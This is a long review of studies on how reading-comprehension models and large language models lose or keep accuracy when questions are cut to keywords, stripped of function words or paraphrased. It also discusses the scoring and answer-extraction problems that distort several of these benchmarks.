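Feng and colleagues attributed the results mainly to overconfidence. Standard training raises the probability of the right answer to each complete question. It includes no nonsense questions for which every answer should get a low probability, so DrQA was never trained to lower its confidence when a question stopped making sense. The researchers compared this with image recognition, where a model can label pure noise with high confidence.

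Overfitting late in training, when a model comes to fit its training examples too closely, does not seem to explain DrQA's overconfidence about nonsense. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on copies of the model saved after each pass through the training data. The early copies should have been less confident if late overfitting were the cause, but they gave similar results.

Another of their findings suggests that the data, as well as the models' confidence, helps explain these results. They used one model to reduce 150 sentences from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three possible verdicts as MNLI. A second model with a different design gave the same verdict as the first on 81.3% of the reduced sentences. Two models guessing independently would agree about a third of the time, so the remaining words probably contained cues that both models had learned from the same dataset.

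As a remedy, the researchers trained the models further on reduced inputs and rewarded them for being unsure. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely. The extra training maximised

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum covers the normal training questions x and their correct answers y. The second covers the reduced questions x̃, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities. The weight on the second sum, λ, was 0.001 for SQuAD.

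After this training, DrQA's accuracy on full SQuAD questions rose from 77.41 to 78.03, and the average reduced question grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words. The Tesla question, previously reduced to "did", now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. A question about whom the Broncos had defeated had previously shrunk to "Who the defeat the". It now became "Who Broncos defeat AFC Championship game", which a person might well type into a search engine.

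People's F1 score on the reduced questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61, still far below the 80.58 for full questions. Training on randomly shortened questions of the same length did not make the reduced questions any longer, so the choice of training examples mattered too. Both of DrQA's accuracy figures are for complete questions, so we can't tell from them whether the training helped with sensible keyword questions or made the model needlessly unsure of them.

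### Half a question, one word or none

Rychalska, Basaj and colleagues (2018), in *How much should you ask?*, ran a similar search on DrQA. They used LIME, a method that repeatedly removes words and estimates how much each one contributes to the answer. They then deleted words from 800 correctly answered questions, starting with the word that contributed least. DrQA still answered "sedimentary" when "What type of rock is found at the Grand Canyon?" was reduced to "type".

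In 32% of cases, the shortest version of the question that DrQA still answered correctly was a single word, often a noun such as "type". In another 10%, it needed at least seven words. An answer counted as correct if it shared at least one word with the expected answer, which is a generous standard. Rychalska and colleagues also found that DrQA answered some full questions incorrectly but got them right after some words were deleted, so the deleted words had sometimes caused the error.

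Shortening questions by a fixed rule produces much worse results. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, kept only the first few words of every question. On SQuAD, the BiDAF model had an F1 score of 77.2 with full questions, 44.6 with the first four words, 25.0 with two and 14.9 with one. The one-word successes came from a different model, DrQA, but most of the contrast probably comes from the method. A search can pick out the questions and words that happen to work, while results under a fixed rule also include the failures.

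The same experiments help explain the models' correct answers. One passage about the hacking of Sony Pictures contains a single date, November 2014. BiDAF gave that date when asked "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" and when asked only "When". If a passage contains just one date, a model that has learned to connect "when" with dates can answer without using the rest of the question. On a dataset called QAngaroo, the first word alone gave an F1 score of 47.5, compared with 49.3 for the whole question. QAngaroo's questions are database entries such as "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England", so the first word specifies the kind of answer.

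Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, repeated the test with BERT, a newer and stronger model. They trained a separate copy on each of five datasets and kept only the first half of each test question, only its first word, or none of it. The scores are F1.

| Dataset | Full question | First half | First word | No question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 49.5 |
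| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 58.7 | 45.8 | 31.8 | 30.4 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 73.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 32.7 |
| QuAC (questions from conversations) | 33.3 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 20.2 |
| NewsQA (questions about news articles) | 60.1 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 13.4 |

On Natural Questions, a model given only the first word of each question still got about two thirds of its full score. To test how well questions could be answered from the type of answer alone, Sen and Saffari wrote a program that returned the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when" and the first place for "where". It scored 35.9 on Natural Questions and 30.0 on SQuAD 2.0, but only 11.3 on NewsQA, whose articles are much longer and so usually contain more people, dates and places.

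On SQuAD 2.0, the model did better with no question than with one word of the question, or even half of it. This is because about half of the test set consists of questions that the passage doesn't answer, for which the correct response is "no answer". Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, also tested a BERT model on SQuAD 2.0 with the questions left empty. It responded "no answer" every time and scored 50.1, getting all the unanswerable questions right and all the others wrong.

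BERT scored 49.5 without seeing a question, about the same as the 50.1 that a model gets by always responding "no answer". Measured against that baseline, it kept almost none of its performance, although dividing 49.5 by its full-question score of 75.6 would suggest that it kept 65%. With one word of the question, it scored 22.8, far below the baseline, probably because a word like "Who" led it to name somebody even when the passage had no answer. Testers should therefore report results for answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

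Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, because the options can reveal the answer. In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) removed the questions from the training data and then tested BERT on complete items. On DREAM, a dataset of dialogues with three options per question, BERT scored 62.2%, compared with 62.8% after normal training. On RACE-M, a set of English exams with four options per question, its score fell from 75.6% to 57.7%, still more than twice the 25% expected from guessing.

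### Deleting only the function words

The experiments described so far removed content words along with function words. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) deleted only stop words from questions given to Neural Programmer, a model that answers questions about tables by choosing a series of operations, such as selecting the first row or finding the highest number. Its accuracy on the test questions fell from 33.5% to 28.5% when the stop words were removed.

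The researchers deleted words only from questions that the model had first answered correctly. The 5 points therefore do not include any gains, and they amount to a flip rate of about 15%.

Mudrakarta and colleagues traced the failures by estimating how much each word contributed to the model's choice of operations. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered an operation called "next". Without "at", the model chose a different operation and gave a wrong answer. But they point out that people who want to be brief might type just "top ethnicity".

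They chose the stop words by hand because standard lists contain words like "after", which matters in "who ranked right after turkey?" But their list included "from", "to", "by" and "only", which can also change an answer. Some of the 5 points may therefore come from questions whose meaning had changed.

Adding words did even more harm than deleting them. Putting "in not a lot of words" before each question lowered accuracy to 20.6%, and putting it at the end lowered accuracy to 10.0%. Putting "please answer" in front lowered it only to 32.3%, because the model had learned to treat "not" as a signal for certain operations but gave little weight to "please" and "answer". When the researchers combined the results for four such phrases, the model still answered only 3.3% of the test questions correctly.

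In their 2019 paper, Sugawara and colleagues removed function words from the passages instead of the questions. They replaced each stop word with a marker for an unknown word, so the remaining words stayed in their original positions. Across ten datasets, BERT kept 89.2% of its original score on average. On the first version of SQuAD, its F1 score fell from 91.5 to 80.7. Removing logical words such as "not", "every" and "if" lowered the scores by only 1.3% on average, so either few questions depended on those words or BERT made little use of them when they did.

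Removing function words from the test passages lowered BERT's SQuAD score by 11 points, partly because the model was not used to such text. When it was also trained on passages without function words, it scored 85.4 on the same test passages, recovering about 5 of those points. In a small check of 20 SQuAD questions that BERT had answered correctly with the full text, all 20 remained answerable by people from the content words.

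These results don't apply directly to shortened questions. A passage can lose an "of" or a "by" with less risk than a question can, because it usually has many more words to make up for the loss and often repeats its main points.

### Why some deletions mattered and others did not

Relying on a few cues can make a model fail in two ways when words are deleted from a question. Its answer stays the same without a word that isn't one of its cues, even if people need that word, as with "Broncos". Deleting a cue can change the answer, even if people would hardly notice the loss, as with "at". *DuReader_robust* found both failures in the same Chinese reading-comprehension models, although their scores fell less on paraphrased questions than on the test of over-stability.

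Training data can lead a model to ignore parts of a question. Welbl and colleagues trained BERT on SQuAD questions about people, dates and numbers whose passages contained only one possible answer of the right type, then tested it on passages with several possible answers of that type. On questions about numbers, its F1 score was 48.0, compared with 80.5 when the training and test questions came from the same mixture. During training, the model could answer these questions by picking the only number in the passage, without learning to use the rest of the question.

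Models can also use word overlap between the question and the passage as a cue. Jia and Liang gave a model the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?" and added the sentence "Tanzania is curbing corruption" to the passage. The model answered "corruption". The added sentence resembled the question closely enough to mislead the model, even though it named the wrong country and didn't explain how corruption was being curbed.

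A model can have trouble telling apart names of the same kind. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) gives the example of a question about the largest city in America in the 1790s. If "Canada" replaces "America", a model may return the same city, because it represents the two countries with very similar numbers.

A model can react correctly to a changed word by relying on a cue from its training data, without understanding the word. Sen and Saffari negated questions, for example by changing "was" to "wasn't", and measured how closely the models' answers still matched the original ones. On Natural Questions, the F1 score against the original answers fell only from 73.5 to 68.9, so that model mostly ignored the negation. On SQuAD 2.0 it fell from 75.6 to 2.0, but this doesn't show that the model understood the negation. 85% of the SQuAD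 2.0 training questions that contained "n't" were unanswerable, so the model could have learned to respond "no answer" whenever it saw those letters.

Deleting words from a question makes it hard to decide what a model should have done, so Welbl and colleagues replaced names instead, as in their question about Robert Oppenheimer. They searched for altered questions to which BERT gave the same answer with higher confidence. With their largest search, they found at least one for 54.7% of the SQuAD 2.0 questions that BERT had attempted. The rate for RoBERTa, a later model from the same family, was 34.5%. Like input reduction, this method searches for failures, so these rates are not error rates for randomly altered questions. Some of the altered questions were faulty, since only 84 in a sample of 100 needed a different answer or had no answer.

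Training on altered questions labelled "no answer" cut BERT's rate from 54.7% to 18.9%. Its overall F1 score stayed at 76.5 because a rise on unanswerable questions, from 76.0 to 80.7, offset a fall on answerable ones, from 77.1 to 72.2.

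## How much accuracy do current models lose without function words?

In the five-level test that Adeyemi and colleagues published in June 2026, three commercial models lost 5.6 to 7.4 percentage points on yes/no questions with a passage when a filter deleted most of the function words. Two smaller models that anyone can download lost about 16 points. When the filter deleted more words, scores fell almost to zero, largely because the scoring program could find no answer in the replies. The commercial models' losses before that further deletion are about as large as the 5 points that Mudrakarta and colleagues measured in 2018 with a much weaker model, but the two tests differ too much to show whether models have become more robust.

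### Yes/no questions with a passage

Adeyemi and colleagues gave eight models all 11,465 questions at every level. Of these questions, 3,270 came from BoolQ. The instruction asked for an accurate and complete answer and did not mention "yes" or "no". The table gives the percentage of BoolQ questions that each of five models answered correctly.

| Model | Full text (L0) | Function words deleted (L1) | Nouns, verbs and numbers (L2) | Nouns and numbers (L3) | First 15 words of L3 (L4) |
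|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 74.1 | 35.7 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 | 46.4 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6 | 77.0 | 38.7 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.4 | 60.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 71.2 | 55.6 | 16.8 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The losses at L1 are larger after accounting for guessing. Retention was 83% for the two Claude models, 77% for GPT-4o, 40% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 26% for Gemma-4-E4B. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7.4 points, or about 240 fewer correct answers overall, and chance variation between runs is unlikely to be the cause.

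Two other models scored too low on the full text for a comparison. Qwen3.5-9B scored 50.0%, the same as random guessing, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 30.0%, which is worse than guessing.

### The filter also shortened the passages

BoolQ items averaged 117 tokens, mostly from the passage, which the filter shortened along with the question. In the question "is harry potter and the escape from gringotts a roller coaster ride", L1 deletes "and", "the", "from" and "a". Most people would still understand the result, "is harry potter escape gringotts roller coaster ride".

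If the tagger labels every word correctly, L2 leaves this question as it was at L1, because only nouns and a verb remain. Any further loss of accuracy on such a question must come from another source, such as the passage. Removing a negation can reverse the passage's meaning. At L1, "has no loops" becomes "has loops", and at L2, "has not won" becomes "has won". A model that reads the altered passage correctly will then give an answer that the program marks wrong.

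GPT-4o's 7.4-point loss therefore combines the effects of shortening the question and shortening the passage. When someone types a short question into a search assistant, the documents it finds are usually intact, so the loss would probably be smaller. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to shorten only the question in one run and only the passage in another.

The filter also changed the options in multiple-choice questions. L2 deletes an option that is a single adjective, such as "cold". Adeyemi and colleagues write that their filter keeps the letters that mark the options, but their published rules don't exempt them. Since "A" is also an article, a tagger could label it as a determiner, which L1 would delete. Damaged options might help explain why GPT-5.4 fell from 90.5% to 56.1% at L1 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options, but lost only 8 points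 on maths problems.

### Replies without a readable answer

A program searched each reply for an answer and counted the reply as wrong if it found none. A person would take the reply "It is an indoor steel roller coaster" as a yes, but a program looking for "yes" or "no" could miss it. A reply that asked what the user meant would also be counted as wrong. The project page by Adeyemi and colleagues describes a check with a looser rule for extracting answers, but the published accuracy figures still count every reply without an extracted answer as wrong.

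Replies like these, in which the program found no answer, must account for most of the near-zero scores. A model that answered "yes" or "no" at random would score about 50%, but GPT-4o scored 5.7% at L3. If at least half of the answers the program could read were correct, it read answers in at most 11.4% of the replies (twice 5.7%) and found none in at least 88.6%.

GPT-4o scored 35.7% at L2, so by the same reasoning, between 35.7% and 71.4% of its replies were readable. It may have been right in all of the readable replies or in only half of them, so the score can't show how much of the text the model still understood.

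Unreadable replies may also explain part of the loss at L1. For example, if the program could read 95% of GPT-4o's replies to the full text and 86% of its replies at L1, the model would have been right in about 86% of the readable replies both times. The whole drop in accuracy would then come from the format of the replies. The paper gives the share of readable replies for only a few cases, and the rest are in its data files.

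In 45 of the project's 80 cases, the program found answers in fewer than 95% of the replies to the full text. Half of the 80 cases come from a second experiment, in which the models received complete questions and had to shorten their answers. The worst case was Claude Sonnet 4.6 on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. The program found an answer in 3.7% of its replies, and the model scored 1.0%. Its score rose to 6.0% when the filter deleted the function words. Adeyemi and colleagues attribute this rise to the extraction problem.

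The second experiment provides a check on the starting scores because its first level also used the full text. The difference is that it included an instruction to reason step by step and put the answer on a final line. The table compares the scores under the two instructions.

| Model | BoolQ, general instruction | BoolQ, final answer line | Maths, general instruction | Maths, final answer line |
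|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 91.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.9 | 85.7 | 22.4 | 95.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6 | 89.7 | 36.2 | 97.1 |

On BoolQ the instruction changed scores by only 3 to 7 points, so the starting scores there are reasonable. The two Claude models' maths scores are useless for measuring the effect of deleted words. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped, but a gap of more than 70 points for Haiku suggests that the program usually failed to find Haiku's answer. Such a program can also pick out the wrong number, such as the nine eggs somebody sells instead of the $18 they earn.

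*How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on translation instructions with spelling mistakes, simplified phrases or casual wording, such as "change lang" followed by two language names and an arrow. The text to be translated was left intact. Simplified phrases did not significantly lower translation quality, but spelling mistakes did. The mistakes mainly made models worse at following the instructions, so that they added unwanted text or answered in the wrong language, and did less harm to the translation itself.

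### Replies cut off by the length limit

The limit on reply length also fell with each level, from 400 tokens at L0 to 20 at L4. On CommonsenseQA, Claude Haiku 4.5's replies averaged 192 tokens at L1, where the limit was 300. They averaged 181 of 200 tokens at L2 and 147 of 150 at L3. Averages this close to the limit mean that most replies reached or nearly reached it, so many were probably cut off before the model gave its answer.

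The scores of 0.0% at L4 in the first experiment are almost no evidence about how well models understand 15 keywords, because replies were limited to 20 tokens. The instruction asked for a complete answer and did not mention the limit, so a model could use all 20 tokens on an introduction. Replies across all eight models averaged 19.8 tokens. The limit leaves enough room for a "yes" or "no" if the model has been told to be brief. In the second experiment, which had the same limit but used complete questions and told models to use no more than 15 tokens, GPT-4o scored 90.8% on BoolQ and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.9%.

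A fairer test would keep the 400-token limit at every level and always ask for "yes" or "no" on a final line. Until someone runs one, the BoolQ results at L1 are the most useful part of the experiment. They probably overstate how much understanding the models lost, because unreadable replies, the lower token limit and altered passages can all reduce the score.

### Maths problems

The GPT models' maths results are easier to interpret, since their starting scores were close to their scores with the final answer line. The test used 1,319 school word problems from GSM8K. At L1, GPT-5.4 fell from 90.8% to 82.8% (91% retention), GPT-4o from 89.8% to 74.4% (83% retention), and Gemma-4-E4B from 65.1% to 42.2% (65% retention).

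The results labeled GPT-5.4 may come from an older model. The paper lists the model version as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", which is an August 2025 version of GPT-5.

The problem about a woman who sells duck eggs shows why the deeper levels lower accuracy so much. In the version on the project page, L1 includes "bakes muffins four, sells rest farmers' market $2 egg". A reader can work out that four eggs go into the muffins, although the words could also mean that she bakes four muffins. At L2, "How much" is gone and the problem ends with "$2 egg make daily", so it no longer contains a question. L3 also deletes "eats", "bakes" and "sells", so the reader has to guess what happens to each group of eggs.

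GPT-4o scored 22.1% at L2 and 5.8% at L3, compared with 41.5% and 18.9% for GPT-5.4. Accuracy fell for at least two reasons: some problems had become impossible to solve, and the models had less room to work through the rest.

### Shorter prompts, longer replies

People who delete function words to save money may pay more. Adeyemi and colleagues found that at L1 the filter saved an average of about 15 tokens per question across the five datasets, but most of the commercial models then wrote longer replies.

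| Model | Change in cost | Change in tokens received | Change in tokens sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +15.4% | +18.0 | −15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +5.1% | +12.9 | −15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +3.1% | +9.9 | −15.7 |
| GPT-4o | −2.6% | +0.1 | −15.3 |

The cost rises because companies charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. At the prices in the paper, GPT-5.4 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Over a million questions, the shorter prompts saved about $19, but the extra output tokens added $180. Output tokens include reasoning that the user never sees, so the visible answers may not have become longer.

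Adeyemi and colleagues describe the longer replies as compensation for the missing words. That fits the numbers, but they did not examine whether the models used the extra text to restore missing information, ask for clarification or repeat the prompt.

The effect does not occur in every model. In *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) shortened the prompts for 1,000 questions in several ways and measured the length of the replies. On average, replies were 1.2 words longer for GPT-3.5-turbo and 1.1 words longer for GPT-4o-mini, but 2.8 words shorter for Claude 3 Haiku. For any given model, the direction of the change was the same with every method, even random deletion of words.

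### Other ways of deleting words

LLMLingua-2, the learned compressor that removed the letters from answer options, lowered accuracy more than the part-of-speech filter did. Across three models and three datasets, average accuracy was 53% at L1, 22% at L2 and 15% with LLMLingua-2 set to keep half the tokens. On the maths problems, the three models scored between 20% and 35%. The LLMLingua-2 paper reported about 79% on the same dataset, but in that test the compressor shortened worked examples that came before the problem.

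The compressor's low average probably has some of the same causes as the collapse under the filter. Given science scores of 6–7% and maths scores of at least 20%, the average on BoolQ can't have been higher than about 20%. That is again far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the program must have failed to find an answer in many replies.

Zhang and colleagues included random deletion as a control, which the filter experiment lacked. The three models they tested averaged 33.7% on GSM8K with complete prompts. Deleting about half of the words at random reduced this to 3.0%, while LLMLingua, an earlier compressor with the same target length, reduced it only to 29.7%. Which words are removed can therefore matter far more than how many, at least in maths problems, where a single missing quantity changes the answer.

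In another test, the researchers removed one common word at a time from 500 questions with short texts and 500 with long ones. Deleting every "the" had almost no effect, but deleting "a" lowered the scores. This surprised them because "a" seems to carry so little information, and they suggested that models might use such words to store intermediate results. A simpler explanation may be that deleting "a" can change or obscure the meaning. "A few" means something different from "few", and "$2 a day" states a rate more clearly than "$2 day". The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

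In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) tested four small models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects with four options per question. They deleted all articles in one condition and a wider list of stop words in another. In a third, they asked GPT-4o to delete only stop words and punctuation that were not needed for the meaning. The scores are percentages.

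| Model | Full text | Articles deleted | Deletions chosen by GPT-4o | Stop words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 43.0 | 41.5 | 40.3 | 36.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.3 | 41.3 | 39.2 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8 | 38.6 | 37.7 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.2 | 35.6 | 34.6 | 33.2 |

No score fell below the 25% expected from guessing, so there is no sign of the extraction problem that spoiled the deeper levels on BoolQ. After correcting for guessing, the models retained 92–95% of their performance without articles, 82–86% after GPT-4o's deletions, and 63–73% without stop words. Some of GPT-4o's deletions may have changed the meaning, but if most did not, models can lose accuracy even when a reader would lose no information.

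The same researchers tested the four models on long texts of up to about 4,000 tokens, in which a few relevant facts were scattered among unrelated passages from books. Deleting stop words lowered accuracy by 4.0 to 8.6 points. Deleting articles lowered it by 3.4 points for Llama 3.2 3B but made no real difference for Llama 3 8B.

Chokshi reported better results for shortened prompts, but only for how similar the replies were to those for the original prompts. He measured this with BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their meaning in context and gives identical texts a score of 1. Without stop words in the prompts, GPT-4o-mini's replies scored 0.913 on average. A model's wording varies a little anyway, so the fair comparison is with 0.978, the score when the prompts were practically unchanged, rather than with 1.

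Open-ended questions had the highest similarity of the eleven kinds of task, at 0.929, when the prompts lost stop words and filler. Chokshi concluded that the model "recovers the same answer" in these cases. But two replies that gave Franklin D. Roosevelt's year of birth as 1882 and 1884 would be almost identical by this measure. A high similarity score therefore doesn't rule out a serious loss of accuracy on factual questions.

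### What function words may do inside a model

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates in a series of steps called layers, using information from other tokens. By the later layers, the numbers for a word like "the" can also contain information about the surrounding text. If the model uses that information, deleting "the" may lower its accuracy even when a human reader would not miss the word.

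To test how much of the earlier text a single token's numbers contain, Razzhigaev and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct that text from one token at a time. Reconstruction worked best from determiners and punctuation and worst from nouns. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) found something similar in models that read text in both directions. In the later layers, a simple classifier could identify a document's topic from the function words almost as well as from the content words.

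These experiments show that the information is present, but a model may not use everything it stores. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) looked for effects on a model's predictions. They chose a content word in an ordinary text, replaced the prepositions before it with line breaks, and measured how much the word's probability fell. As a control, they replaced the same number of content words.

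In OPT-1.3B, a model from Meta, replacing the prepositions among the preceding 50 tokens lowered the next word's probability by 0.094, compared with 0.063 for content words. Among the preceding five tokens, replacing content words had the larger effect, lowering the probability by 0.126, compared with 0.064 for prepositions. Prepositions had no such special role in Llama 3.2 1B at any of the 21 distances tested. Dangal and Shakya suggest that the models differ because of how they keep track of word order. Llama's calculations directly include the distance between two words, whereas OPT may have learned to use prepositions to keep track of position.

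The researchers also increased the models' attention to function words, which determines how strongly those words influence the processing of later words. Attention rose by 16–24%, but the predictions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B did not improve. They conclude that function words help through the information a model computes at those positions, and that extra attention to them adds nothing. Their estimates are rough, since repeated runs of the replacement experiment differed by up to a factor of two.

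Deleting a word also moves all the later words forward, and this shift seems to lower accuracy by itself. Yang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type models and tested them on pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. Deleting the function words lowered accuracy more than leaving them in place and blocking all exchange of information with them, so the models had benefited from the positions of the function words as well as from the words themselves. People who shorten their questions delete words, so experiments that only block or replace them may underestimate the effect.

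Unfamiliarity might explain some of the lost accuracy, because a model trained on normal English has seen few sentences without function words. Yang and colleagues also trained and tested a model only on text without function words. It chose the grammatical sentence in 60.7% of pairs, compared with 72.7% for the model trained and tested on normal English. Training on the shortened style therefore didn't make up for the missing words. The test measures grammar, though, and a model that fails it can still correctly answer a shortened question such as "tallest mountain Scotland".

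Other experiments suggest that models rely mostly on content words. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) found that content words more than 20 tokens back affected an older language model's predictions, but function words at that distance did not. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) disrupted the way several models processed keywords and concluded that the models rely almost entirely on keywords to retrieve information from a text. Its method caused more disruption in texts with more of the chosen keywords, so the size of the effect is hard to compare between texts.

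These findings are consistent with a moderate loss at L1, with content words carrying most of the information a model needs and function words adding some. But the experiments on grammar and prepositions used models with at most about 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). None had been trained to follow instructions, and Dangal and Shakya warn against applying their results to chatbots or the largest models.

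### Newer models and open-ended questions

As of early December 2026, no known test had measured how deleting function words affects the accuracy of the strongest models of that time. The eight models in the main experiment are older or much smaller. Larger models may lose less accuracy, as the commercial models did on BoolQ, but a handful of models with different training and uncertain extraction rates can't establish a trend.

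No known test had measured accuracy on open-ended factual questions either. Adeyemi and colleagues make no claim about such questions, which their datasets do not include. Chokshi included 100 open-ended questions but compared only the wording of the replies.

The BoolQ results are a poor substitute for closed-book results. Closed-book questions come with no passage to make up for a missing word, so the loss could be larger. It could also be smaller, because the filter has no passage to damage and a question like "when Franklin D. Roosevelt born" contains everything the model needs to retrieve the answer.

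## Do answers change when a question is rephrased with the same meaning?

Rephrasing a question usually moves a model's average accuracy by only a few points, but it changes the answers to many individual questions. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on paraphrased factual questions and maths problems. In one case, accuracy stayed the same while 23% of the individual verdicts changed. The new wording is probably not the only cause, because some paraphrases slightly change the meaning, and a model that is unsure of an answer may change it even when the wording stays the same.

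### Steady averages and changing answers

The questions came from four sets: 1,129 short, difficult factual questions from SimpleQA, 511 questions from TruthfulQA that invite common misconceptions, 989 school maths problems from GSM8K, and 152 harder maths problems from MATH-500. The thirteen models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and nine Llama and Qwen models with at most 32 billion parameters. They answered the factual questions without reference material.

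GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases under varying instructions to reorder the clauses, use safe synonyms, switch between active and passive voice, or adopt a formal, casual or polite tone. After checks on overlap and meaning, an average of 8.4 paraphrases remained for each GSM8K problem.

GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in the original wording and 37.4% on average across the paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues also compared the verdict on each original answer (correct, incorrect or not attempted) with the most common verdict across the different wordings. The two verdicts differed on 13.9% of the questions (the mismatch rate). But GPT-4.1's accuracy by the most common verdict was 38.4%, almost the same as its accuracy on the original wording.

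GPT-4.1's gains and losses in correct answers nearly cancelled out. Going by the published flip rates, it stopped answering about 4.3% of the questions correctly and started answering about 4.4% correctly. On another 5.2%, it switched between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer.

The highest mismatch rates in the main results, just over 23%, come from two of the smallest models. Qwen3 1.7B reached 23.1% on TruthfulQA, with an accuracy of 16.9% both times, and Qwen3 0.6B reached 23.3% on MATH-500. The mismatch rate can be high even when accuracy doesn't change. Qwen3 0.6B had almost no correct answers on SimpleQA in any wording, but its mismatch rate was still 9.1% because it switched between wrong answers and refusals. Those switches matter to the person asking, even though the model didn't lose answers it knew.

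The flip rate excludes those cases because it covers only questions the model first answered correctly. The table gives results for three of the models as percentages.

| Model and dataset | Right in original wording | Average across paraphrases | Flip rate | Right in every paraphrase | Right in at least one paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 11.3 | 25.0 | 49.2 |
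| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8 | 17.4 | 31.9 | 7.6 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, SimpleQA | 15.7 | 15.2 | 16.6 | 8.4 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 5.8 | 58.5 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6 | 55.8 | 11.2 | 40.2 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, TruthfulQA | 70.6 | 68.2 | 7.5 | 48.9 | 82.0 |

GPT-4o had a flip rate of 31.9% on SimpleQA, where a flip can be a refusal. By the most common verdict, it declined 65.6% of the questions, up from 55.8% in the original wording, and its share of wrong answers fell from 24.4% to 18.1%. Many of its flips were therefore probably from a right answer to no answer. On GSM8K, all three models had flip rates of about 2%.

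Larger models were generally more stable. Letting the Qwen3 models reason at length before answering lowered the mismatch rate for all six sizes on TruthfulQA, for example from 15.7% to 8.0% for the 8B model, but raised it for four of the six on SimpleQA. Reasoning can help a model recognize that a question is misleading, but it can't supply an obscure fact the model never learned.

### One right answer in several tries

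GPT-4.1 answered 49.2% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in at least one paraphrase, 11 percentage points more than in the original wording. Faghih and colleagues take this as evidence of "latent knowledge", which the model has but retrieves only with some wordings. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely on open-ended questions. Someone guessing the capital of France, for example, would have thousands of cities to choose from.

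But models rarely guess from thousands of options. Suppose a model knows in which decade an artist was born and picks one of the ten years at random. If each try is right with probability p, the chance of at least one right answer in k independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.1, this is 10% for one try and 57% for eight. Answers to similar questions are not independent, so the real increase is smaller, but more tries can never lower the figure. Similarly, adding paraphrases can never raise the share of questions answered correctly in every paraphrase. If answers were independent, a model with a 95% chance of being right on each paraphrase would have a 66% chance of being right on all eight.

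A fairer test of hidden knowledge would ask the original question eight times, with some randomness in the answers, and compare the results with those from eight paraphrases. If the paraphrases produced more right answers, the improvement would be due to the wording. Faghih and colleagues describe repeated sampling as a complementary kind of test but don't report this comparison.

Their other results give some reason for doubt. GPT-4.1 answered at least one paraphrase correctly for 49.2% of the SimpleQA questions, but "correct" was its most common verdict for only 38.4%. So for most of the questions that make up the difference, it answered only a minority of the paraphrases correctly.

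The researchers also had models write their own paraphrases before answering, to help them retrieve stored knowledge. Six of seven models got more SimpleQA questions right, while GPT-4o got worse, but most of the six also guessed far more often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and its wrong ones from 39.5% to 68.2%, while its refusals fell by about 32 points. GPT-4.1 is better evidence for the method because its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% with almost no additional wrong ones.

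### Did the paraphrases keep the meaning?

People who checked the GSM8K paraphrases agreed that the meaning was the same in 92.4% of the pairs, the lowest figure for the four datasets. The other 7.6% may explain why all 13 models, from the weakest to the strongest, lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points of average accuracy. If about one paraphrase in twenty had changed a quantity or left one out, every competent model would lose about that much. The most common verdict would hardly change, because each question's good paraphrases would outnumber the bad one. GPT-4.1's average accuracy fell from 94.0% to 89.7%, but its accuracy by the most common verdict was 93.6%.

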